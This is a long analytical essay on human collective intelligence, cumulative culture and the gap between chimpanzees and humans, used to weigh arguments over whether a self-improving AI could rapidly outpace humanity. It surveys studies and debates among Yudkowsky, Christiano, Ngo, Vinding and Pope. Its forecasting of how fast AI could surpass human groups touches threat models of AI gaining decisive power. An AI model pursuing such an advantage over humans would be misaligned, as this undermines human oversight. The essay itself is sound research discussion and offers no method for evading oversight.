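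The members' intelligence only weakly predicted this collective factor. Across both studies, the factor correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. The average could therefore account for about 2 percent of the differences between groups, and the top member's intelligence for about 4 percent. Groups did better when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes and when a few people didn't dominate the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eye test.

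Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, got a very different result from three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for around 80 percent of the differences in group intelligence, and for all of them in a statistical model that tried to correct for measurement error. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. If they are right, the collective factor mostly reflects the intelligence of the individual members.

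The largest analysis since then favours the original view. In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, Riedl, Kim, Gupta and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill did. Two of the researchers, Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone, also worked on the 2010 study, so the analysis is not a fully independent test. Still, its much larger dataset makes Bates and Gupta's highest estimate hard to believe. Individual ability probably matters more than the tiny correlations of 2010 suggest, since noisy tests make any correlation look weaker.

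Even if the collective intelligence factor were well established, it would not measure whether a group beats its best member working alone, which is the comparison that matters most for a lone superhuman machine. These studies only rank groups against other groups. If many quiz teams regularly outvote their one expert, the expert's ability will be only weakly related to the team's score, even though each expert would have done better alone. A weak link between group performance and individual intelligence can therefore mean that groups waste their members' talent.

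### Teams in science

Navigators and pilots mostly apply knowledge that already exists. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour warned Hutchins that traditional psychologists would use this against him. They could accept that ordinary sailors think as a group but still credit the charts and instruments to great individual minds, such as the mapmaker Mercator. Latour replied that historians have found that people share the work of major discoveries too, and wrote that "laboratories think" and "communities discover".

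Publication records give some support to a milder claim, that teams tend to produce more influential research than individuals. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) analysed 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Team papers in these fields received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By then they were also 6.3 times as likely to receive at least 1,000 citations. The trend towards teams was much weaker in the arts and humanities, where single authors still wrote over 90 percent of papers.

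Larger teams have more colleagues who might cite them, but their citation advantage remained when Wuchty and colleagues excluded authors' citations of their own work. A harder problem is that scientists weren't randomly assigned to teams. Able researchers attract collaborators and money, and expensive experiments may draw attention regardless of who runs them. A list of authors also doesn't show who had the main idea. One person may have had it, while the others supplied the equipment and measurements needed to test it.

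Research teams grew between 1955 and 2000 while human brains hardly changed, so something about the work must have made collaboration more worthwhile. If researchers collaborate because no one can master enough specialities, a machine that has learned many of them could manage with fewer collaborators. Greater knowledge will help much less if they collaborate because an experiment needs many hands and instruments.

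### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. They discussed the position on a public forum, four young chess masters recommended moves, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months.

In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky uses this game as evidence that human groups combine their abilities inefficiently. Kasparov won with one brain against thousands, so the extra brains added far less than their number would suggest. Yudkowsky presumes this was because speech carries so little information between brains. If he is right about this inefficiency, a machine could beat a thousand people working together without having the processing power of a thousand people.

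The game does show that the number of people in a group is a poor measure of its ability, since Kasparov would otherwise have had no chance. This weakens any argument that a single system could never rival humanity simply because humanity has billions of brains.

It is less clear that slow speech was to blame. The players wrote their analysis down and had about a day for each move. Someone still had to combine thousands of suggestions, and a vote does this badly because it counts careless and careful opinions equally. The *Palau*'s crew, by contrast, needed only three digits from a sailor for each landmark. People can work together well while exchanging very little information if the task divides neatly and everyone knows what to pass on.

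More communication can even make a group's conclusions worse. Hutchins simulated groups of simple neural networks that influenced one another while interpreting the same situation. When this influence was too strong from the start, the networks quickly converged, sometimes on an interpretation that fitted the evidence poorly. Faster links between minds would therefore help only if the group could also maintain different opinions for a while, and the same may be true of a team of AI agents.

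Kasparov was not on the World's team and was much stronger than nearly everyone who was, so his win does not show that the World played worse than its best member would have. To judge that, one would want to know how its strongest member would have done against him alone. The course of the game suggests that individual skill and collaboration both mattered. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers and fifteen years old, found a new idea on the tenth move that took the game away from known openings. Other players helped to analyse the complicated positions that followed, and the World held out far longer than most of its members could have alone.

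Kasparov, too, owed part of his strength to other people. As a boy he studied at the school of Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, and he learned from the recorded games of players who died long before he was born.

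## How knowledge builds up across generations

In 1860 Robert Burke set out to lead the first European expedition across Australia from south to north. From a base camp at Cooper's Creek, in the interior, he took three men, five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They reached the tidal swamps of the north coast, but one man died on the way back. The others, Burke, William Wills and John King, reached the camp after about four months and found that their support crew had recently left. They headed for the nearest settlement and soon ran out of food again. The local Aboriginal people, the Yandruwandha, had plenty of bread and fish, but Burke and Wills died among them in 1861.

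Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how Burke, Wills and King tried hard to live off the land. They failed to trap birds and rats, and they couldn't work out how to catch the fish in the creek they walked along. They noticed that the local Yandruwandha people made bread from nardoo, a water fern, and began making it themselves. They ate what seemed to be enough, yet they grew steadily weaker. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and that the resulting disease, beriberi, hastened the deaths of Burke and Wills. The Yandruwandha prepared the plant in a way that removed the enzyme. King survived because they took him in and fed him until a rescue party came.

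Such disasters were common enough that *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) refers to a "lost European explorer experiment". Its main example is Sir John Franklin, whose two ships became trapped in the ice off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. The crews had a large library and food for three years, but they all died. Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

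These stories are not really experiments, since people remember the explorers who died better than those who coped. Pride also played a part, as Burke disliked depending on people he thought inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*. Still, nobody has reason to think the Yandruwandha were born cleverer than the explorers, so the difference must lie in what they had learned. It is harder to say how a far more intelligent castaway would have done. Such a person might well have invented a fish trap, but the danger of nardoo would have been much harder to work out, because the bread seemed nourishing and the harm took weeks to appear.

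### Copying, improving and choosing a teacher

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that builds up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the Central Inuit, who had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. Short bows made from these materials tend to break. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back, wide in the middle and curved away from the archer, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, where bending stretches the wood. A beginner could learn to make such a bow in a few years but would be very unlikely to invent one.

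Copying is easier than finding things out, but that alone does not make a species better off. Henrich and McElreath describe a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers that shows why. In the model, conditions keep changing, and some people learn by trial and error while others copy. Copiers do very well while they are rare, because they benefit from other people's mistakes without having to make their own. As their numbers grow, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn by trial and error. At that point the whole population does no better, on average, than one in which nobody copies.

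Copying helps a population only if it makes new knowledge easier to acquire or better. It can do this if people trust their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. It can also let small improvements accumulate. A small random change to a decent bow will improve it about half the time, while a large one will nearly always spoil it. A lone inventor who starts from nothing therefore makes slow progress, all of which is lost when the inventor dies, whereas an apprentice starts from a bow that already works.

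Accurate copying preserves these gains, and people copy very closely. Children reproduce even pointless steps that chimpanzees tend to skip. People also choose whom to copy. Boyd and colleagues imagine a hunter whose uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in its sinew. Only the plait makes a difference, but the hunter copies all three features, so his bow improves without his knowing why.

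Inuit hunters in West Greenland improved their kayaks in a similarly haphazard way, through both reasoning and accident. They could not shoot from a kayak because it veered off course when they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried to steady his by fixing a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. The plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but their rudders were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders worked, and over the next fifty years further small changes turned them into the modern kayak keel.

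### Henrich's model

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this process with a formula relating skill to the number of people learning from one another. Suppose *N* people differ in some skill, such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short, a few come close, and occasionally someone surpasses the expert through luck or a successful experiment.

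Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. The most common result lies a distance *α* below the expert's skill, so *α* is large when a skill is hard to copy. *β* measures the spread of the results and is large when learners approach the task in very different ways. Because of the long tail, the average is *βε* above the most common result, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577.

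The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in four steps.

1. If the commonest skill in the present generation is *a*, the average is *a* + *βε*.
2. The best of *N* people will on average have a skill of *a* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger groups have better experts.
3. Learners who copy that expert have a commonest result *α* lower, and an average *βε* above that. Their average is therefore *a* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*) − *α* + *βε*.
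4. Subtracting the old average leaves the change:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Copying errors pull skill down by *α* in each generation, and the chance of a good result among many learners pushes it up. Skill grows only if the push is stronger, which requires

*N* > exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*).

The threshold rises steeply as a skill gets harder to copy. The table shows the threshold for three skills and the change per generation, in units of *β*, for groups of 4,000 and 1,000 learners.

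| *α*/*β* | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 | Change with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it will keep improving at the easiest of these skills but gradually lose the one of medium difficulty, even though its members are as clever as before. A gifted individual may reinvent the lost technique, but unless enough others are learning it, the group will lose it again through copying errors.

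Each additional learner helps less than the one before, because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds only as much as going from one to a thousand. Better copying has a much larger effect: if *α*/*β* falls from 8 to 4, the number of learners needed drops from about 1,670 to about 31. The model therefore implies that better learners could manage with a far smaller society, although people often cite it to show how little individual intelligence matters. The formula also doesn't require the *N* attempts to come from different people, which matters for AI systems that engineers can copy.

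### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed spears and several sorts of net. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at that time. Leaving out children, and assuming men and women learned different skills, there were about 1,000 possible learners for each skill, or 800 if older people no longer learned new ones.

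On this account, isolation reduced *N* below the threshold for difficult skills but not for easy ones. Some archaeological evidence fits this. At Rocky Cape, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago they had stopped making bone tools, while their stone tools had become somewhat finer. Fish bones also disappear about 3,800 years ago. That looks like the loss of a major source of food, though the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that in that case Tasmanians never took up fishing, which would be just as puzzling on a cool island with rich waters.

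Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians chose what suited their climate. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept out the cold and wet better than clothes. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder and offered much the same food. Its people had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and durable bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to believe that a cold coast alone leads people to give up such tools and clothing. But the two regions differ in many ways, and contact with neighbours brings in ready-made inventions as well as more learners.

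In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the whole account. They note that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped, they still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and passed on a large store of songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. According to the model, they should have lost the hardest skills first.

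The two sides disagree even about what kind of boats the Tasmanians had. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians continued to make, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to swim beside and pull.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, which they leave for a separate paper. That is a sensible retreat. Henrich had always written that Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" most of the missing tools, and if mainlanders invented many of them after rising seas cut Tasmania off, Tasmanians never had those tools. The Tasmanian record would then show slower progress in a small population, which is consistent with the formula but also with many simpler explanations.

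A better documented loss occurred among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. Boyd and colleagues report that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and no *leisters*, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch char, even though char were plentiful in the streams. They remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with all three, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

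The Polar Inuit case is stronger evidence for the dependence claim than the tales of lost explorers. The Polar Inuit knew their own country, badly needed the tools and knew roughly what they were, but still did not reinvent them in forty years. The case does not test Henrich's formula, because the skills were lost when the experts died suddenly, not through generations of bad copying.

### Testing the effect of group size

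Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person available. They argue that in many small societies, children learn chiefly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no link to skill if people learn only from a parent, and no reliable link if they copy at random or follow the majority.

Henrich had considered parents in 2004. If people copy the expert a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

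Δ*z* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)],

so change is slower but the threshold stays where it was. This version assumes that copying a parent loses nothing on average, which is generous. The conclusion survives without the assumption, however, provided that enough people copy the expert. For the easiest skill in the table, 616 of them will do, so a population of 1,232 is enough if half of all learners seek out the expert, and one of about 12,300 if only one in twenty does. What matters is whether people look beyond their parents at all. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that they do, especially where skill varies a lot. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their fathers.

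Maxime Derex and colleagues set group size directly in a 2013 laboratory experiment, putting 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Larger groups developed more effective designs, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Whether larger groups did better evidently depends on what one thinks a group of 16 should have achieved.

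Another experiment suggests why larger numbers might not help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes successive "generations" of people making paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy. Yet of these groups, only people who saw a single predecessor's work improved their flight distances, and they improved about as much as people practising alone. The others may have struggled to keep several designs in mind. Henrich's formula assumes that finding and studying the best model takes no effort, which is clearly untrue for people with limited memory and a few minutes to spare.

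Real societies provide a test over longer periods. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups at the time of early contact with Europeans. The largest group, Hawaii, had 275,000 people. They measured how complicated a tool was by counting its working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives two of their examples: a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

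*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same relationship in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of running short of food, which some anthropologists think drives people to make better tools, explained no significant additional variation.

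Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation. Two supported a population effect. The other six did not, and most of those pointed to environmental risk. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* likewise found that hunter-gatherers' tools vary with risk and with how often people move camp, which makes sense because people who move camp have to carry everything they own.

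Henrich and colleagues object that these studies count the wrong people. The theory is about how many people share knowledge, and a band of 200 that trades and marries widely may belong to a network of thousands. They are right about the theory, but it is hard to test until someone measures the contact between groups, because any population count that doesn't fit can be explained by unrecorded contact.

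Even the favourable results leave the cause uncertain. Better fishing gear feeds more people, so good tools may lead to large populations as well as result from them. Larger societies also have specialists, such as full-time canoe-builders, who get far more practice than someone who builds one canoe in a lifetime. Neither of the favourable studies allowed for this. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* adds two simpler mechanisms: more people have more ideas, and a technique that many people know is less likely to die out by accident. Larger populations probably do help, mainly among farmers and fishers, but the evidence is too inconsistent to support a precise threshold like the ones in the table.

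### How much people need to understand

A population can accumulate useful knowledge with little understanding of why it works. Boyd and colleagues describe Fijian women who avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. The forbidden species often carry dangerous toxins, so the taboos protect mothers and babies. The women share the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them, which suggests that the rules pass from person to person without an explanation.

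Changing a traditional practice on the basis of a little reasoning can sometimes do harm. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still cause serious illness over the years. A cook who sensibly stopped once the bitterness had gone would save work, but the remaining cyanide would slowly poison the family.

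Derex and colleagues (2019) reproduced this sort of blind improvement in the laboratory. Volunteers adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person after the first saw the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people at the end were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory. This did not improve their successors' overall understanding, partly because people who received a half-right theory were less likely to try anything it did not cover.

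The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. He holds that humans live in a "cognitive niche" in which they build mental models of cause and effect and use them to invent tools, traps and medicines within a single lifetime. Boyd and colleagues quote him as saying that such inventions "arise by mental design" before feedback refines them. Pinker and others who share his view, including the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, accept that people learn from one another. But they think that what spreads is largely the product of individual insight, and that copying mainly saves other people from having to work it out again.

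The wheel experiment is weaker evidence against this view than it may seem. The wheel's four movable weights allowed a limited number of arrangements, and each trial gave an exact speed within seconds. Under those conditions, people can improve almost anything by making small changes and keeping what works. Finding a vaccine that way would be much harder. The Fijian taboos and the treatment of manioc are more impressive because their benefits are so hard to see, but both practices had many generations to develop.

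Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple simulated learners build virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to new inventions, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected, much as Hutchins's simulated networks reached better interpretations when they did not influence one another too strongly at first.

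The qualifier "in the same amount of time" matters to the limit claim because a group of ten working for an hour puts in ten hours of work. Its advantage over one person therefore doesn't show that a group thinks in a way no individual could. A person can't live long enough to make up the difference, but a machine that works faster and doesn't forget might make it up, at least where it can test ideas as quickly as it has them.

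The dispute about understanding also affects how much we can infer from history. If Pinker is right that reasoning has driven human invention all along, a better reasoner should invent more. If Boyd and colleagues are right, people developed their present techniques with surprisingly little understanding of them, and may have missed many improvements that a mind with a better grasp of causes would see. Such a mind would still have had to learn about the nardoo from someone who knew, or from a trial on a volunteer lasting several weeks.

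## Brains, upbringing and the gap between chimpanzees and humans

Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and some groups crack nuts with stones. None of their tools is as elaborate as the Inuit bow, and they have nothing like writing or science. Both sides of the dispute over self-improving AI appeal to this gap, since no other species has become so much more powerful than its close relatives.

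Supporters of an intelligence explosion argue from brains:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are now about three times as large, but they have most of the same parts.
2. Humans build nuclear power stations, and chimpanzees build nothing of the kind.
3. A modest change in a brain can therefore bring an enormous change in power.
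4. A modest improvement to an AI might do the same, and engineers can make one much faster than evolution could.

Critics argue from culture:

1. People 50,000 years ago could presumably have learned physics if anyone had been there to teach them, but they had no physics, farms or metal tools.
2. Most of the growth in human power since then came from accumulated knowledge, because brains changed little.
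3. Knowledge can begin to accumulate only once.
4. A better machine brain will add to the existing stock of knowledge, but it won't repeat the original leap.

One argument compares humans with chimpanzees, which have different brains, while the other compares people today with people 50,000 years ago, who had nearly the same brains. Each could be right about its own comparison, since better brains may have let culture begin and culture may explain most of the growth in human abilities since then. If so, the dispute is about what an even better brain could do with the culture that now exists.

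### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

One way to look for the difference is to test children before they have had much education. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Under the researchers' *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and children use those skills to acquire most other human abilities. They therefore expected the children to do better than the apes only at social tasks. If humans instead have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at every task.

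The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, the apes and children had to follow someone's gaze, work out what a person was trying to do, or copy a solution. To get food out of a tube, apes bit the tube or tried to break it, while children copied the experimenter, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

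| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communicating | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The totals fit the hypothesis very well, but the separate scores fit it less well. Chimpanzees were far better than the children with the stick. On the other three tasks about causes, such as using a rattling sound to work out where a reward was, the children averaged 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues accept that what distinguishes humans may be that they understand unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to Pinker's view that humans survive by reasoning about cause and effect.

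The social total also depends heavily on copying, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

It is also unclear how well these tests detect differences in intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely separate baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two understand the physical world equally well. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead.

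Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons are unfair to apes. The apes take the tests in cages, and most have seen much less human pointing and give-and-take than any toddler has. In an earlier experiment, children were better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human cultural surroundings and did about as well as the children. Two animals are weak evidence, but their scores suggest that part of the gap in social skills comes from experience.

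An ape's upbringing can affect its physical skills too. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compares orphaned apes with apes raised by their mothers. The orphans did as well on social tasks but worse on physical ones, mainly because of one task about the properties of tools.

### Learning what one could not invent

Some researchers doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They think a chimpanzee may learn from others where food is, but works out for itself how to get it. If so, chimpanzee traditions can never go beyond what a single chimpanzee could invent, and their culture cannot accumulate.

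van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. They installed a box that worked like a vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. Each group had the box and plenty of balls for three months. The animals were keen enough to break the lid off once in each group, but none of them worked the drawer.

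The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the 64 untrained chimpanzees learned the trick. All 14 had seen it done at least nine times. Many others watched often and never learned, including Maggie, who saw 289 successful attempts.

Bees can do something similar. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) describes a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps, with no reward for the first. Untrained bees failed to open it alone, but some learned how by watching trained bees. To train those bees, the researchers had to temporarily add a reward after the first step.

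So humans are not the only animals that can learn a technique they would not have invented. This weakens any account in which humans have cultural transmission and apes don't. It also makes the gap more puzzling, because chimpanzees have some ability to learn from each other but haven't built up anything like human technology. In both experiments, humans invented the solution and trained the first animal to use it.

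Part of the answer may be how reliably each species copies. Suppose each learner passes a skill on successfully with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of individuals in the chain who have the skill is

1 / (1 − *p*).

If each attempt at copying has a 90 percent chance of success, the chain lasts for ten individuals on average, compared with 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Because of this effect, AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, culture may become much more useful quite abruptly as a species gets better at copying. A small improvement in brains could then have a large effect through culture, and it would be pointless to ask which of the two was responsible.

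### Exchanging the upbringing

A more direct way to separate the effects of brains and upbringing is to raise a chimpanzee like a human child. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald, treating the two as alike as they could for nine months. Gua was ahead at first in some everyday skills and learned to respond to many spoken phrases, but she never said a word. Donald began to imitate Gua's calls.

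Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy in the late 1940s. After years of training, she could say about four rough words, including "mama" and "cup". Speech was a poor test, since chimpanzees have little control over their voices, and later researchers used hand signs or symbols on a keyboard instead.

The best results came from Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers in the United States and picked up his first symbols while they were trying to teach his adoptive mother. At age eight, he carried out about 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But his own messages remained very short, and he did not go on to master what the girl would learn over the next few years. Home-raised apes became more capable than other apes in some respects, but even with teachers, tools and a language around them, they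 could learn only a little of what a human child would have learned.

The opposite case would be a human child who grew up without human contact, but the stories of "feral" children are very poor evidence of what would happen. Victor, a boy of about twelve whom villagers caught in southern France around 1800, learned to recognise some written words but hardly spoke. The physician Philippe Pinel thought Victor had been disabled from birth, which might also explain why he was abandoned. The only real source for Kamala and Amala, two Indian girls said to have lived with wolves, is the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later investigators have found good reasons to doubt his account.

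The authorities in Los Angeles found Genie in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life. She later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Researchers who studied her could not tell whether she had been disabled before her confinement, and they could not separate the effects of isolation from those of hunger and abuse.

Research in Romanian orphanages gives much firmer evidence about milder deprivation. Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned 136 young children to foster families or continued care in an institution. At four and a half, the institutional group had an average IQ of 73 and the foster group 81. Children from the same city who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. Only the eight-point difference between the first two groups comes from random assignment. The gap between them and the third group may partly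 reflect other differences between the families. Children who moved to foster care earlier generally recovered better.

Some of this harm can fade. One group of Romanian children had spent more than six months in an institution before British families adopted them. By early adulthood, low IQ had become about as rare in this group as among other British adoptees, although many still had social or attention problems.

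The orphans show that human intelligence needs care and company to develop properly, which supports the dependence claim. But they had some of both, and nearly all learned to talk. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. They may well be right, but nobody has tested this or could do so ethically.

Deaf children in Nicaragua provide some evidence of what human brains can contribute without a ready-made language. From the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought together children who had communicated at home with improvised gestures. Their teachers tried, mostly without success, to teach them spoken Spanish. The children pooled their gestures, and younger arrivals turned the result into a full language with its own grammar. They did have the tools and customs of the society around them, but they created a language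 together, whereas the home-raised apes made only limited progress with the languages people tried to teach them.

### A leap that could happen only once

The writer Magnus Vinding defends the critics' argument particularly clearly in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). Vinding thinks it is misleading to say, as people often do, that superhuman AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, because the difference between humans and chimpanzees is a step from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, and chimpanzees have neither. A later advance can improve on these things but can't introduce them again. Similarly, future biologists may refine the theory of evolution, but they can't discover it for the first time again.

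Vinding also places most of the leap well after the split from chimpanzees, between early humans and modern ones. On this view, people who credit the leap to individual brains will expect far too much from an improved brain in a single machine. Vinding therefore thinks it unlikely that one AI will suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, and expects the growth of AI to be more like economic growth.

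The reasoning is sound for the particular steps it describes, but every first happens only once, and there were more after culture began. Writing, printing and experimental science came long afterwards, and each changed how fast knowledge could grow. Machines may bring others, such as copying everything one mind has learned into a thousand others within minutes. Calling that an improvement doesn't settle whether it would make as much difference as the beginning of culture, which depends on its effects.

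Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is already wide. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at about 3,600. The best player would then be much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Vinding admits that chess is a limited game. This weakens the example considerably, because perfect play sets a ceiling on chess ability, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling in medicine or engineering.

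### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to a different step in the argument from brains. He allows that a simple change may have made our ancestors much better at technology. But evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for inventing things, doing science or accumulating culture, he argues, so such a change could easily have gone unmade for millions of years. AI developers do want their systems to be good at these things, so they should find the useful changes early, while their systems are still weak, and progress should be smoother.

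In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gave only about a 30 percent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. For example, researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about an early version. Developers also leave most of the details of a modern AI to its training process, which may reward something slightly different from what they want. But they can see which systems are more useful and change course within months, which evolution could not do.

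In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope tries to explain the whole human leap. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reliably pass to the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, it carries forward roughly 100,000 updates for every step of genetic evolution.

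The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much one update to a brain is worth compared with a generation of natural selection, but they do show how much learning was being wasted. Pope argues that AI has no comparable waste left to remove. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run rather than millions of short runs whose learning they then discard. AI also trains directly on what people have written, so it has had cultural transmission from the start.

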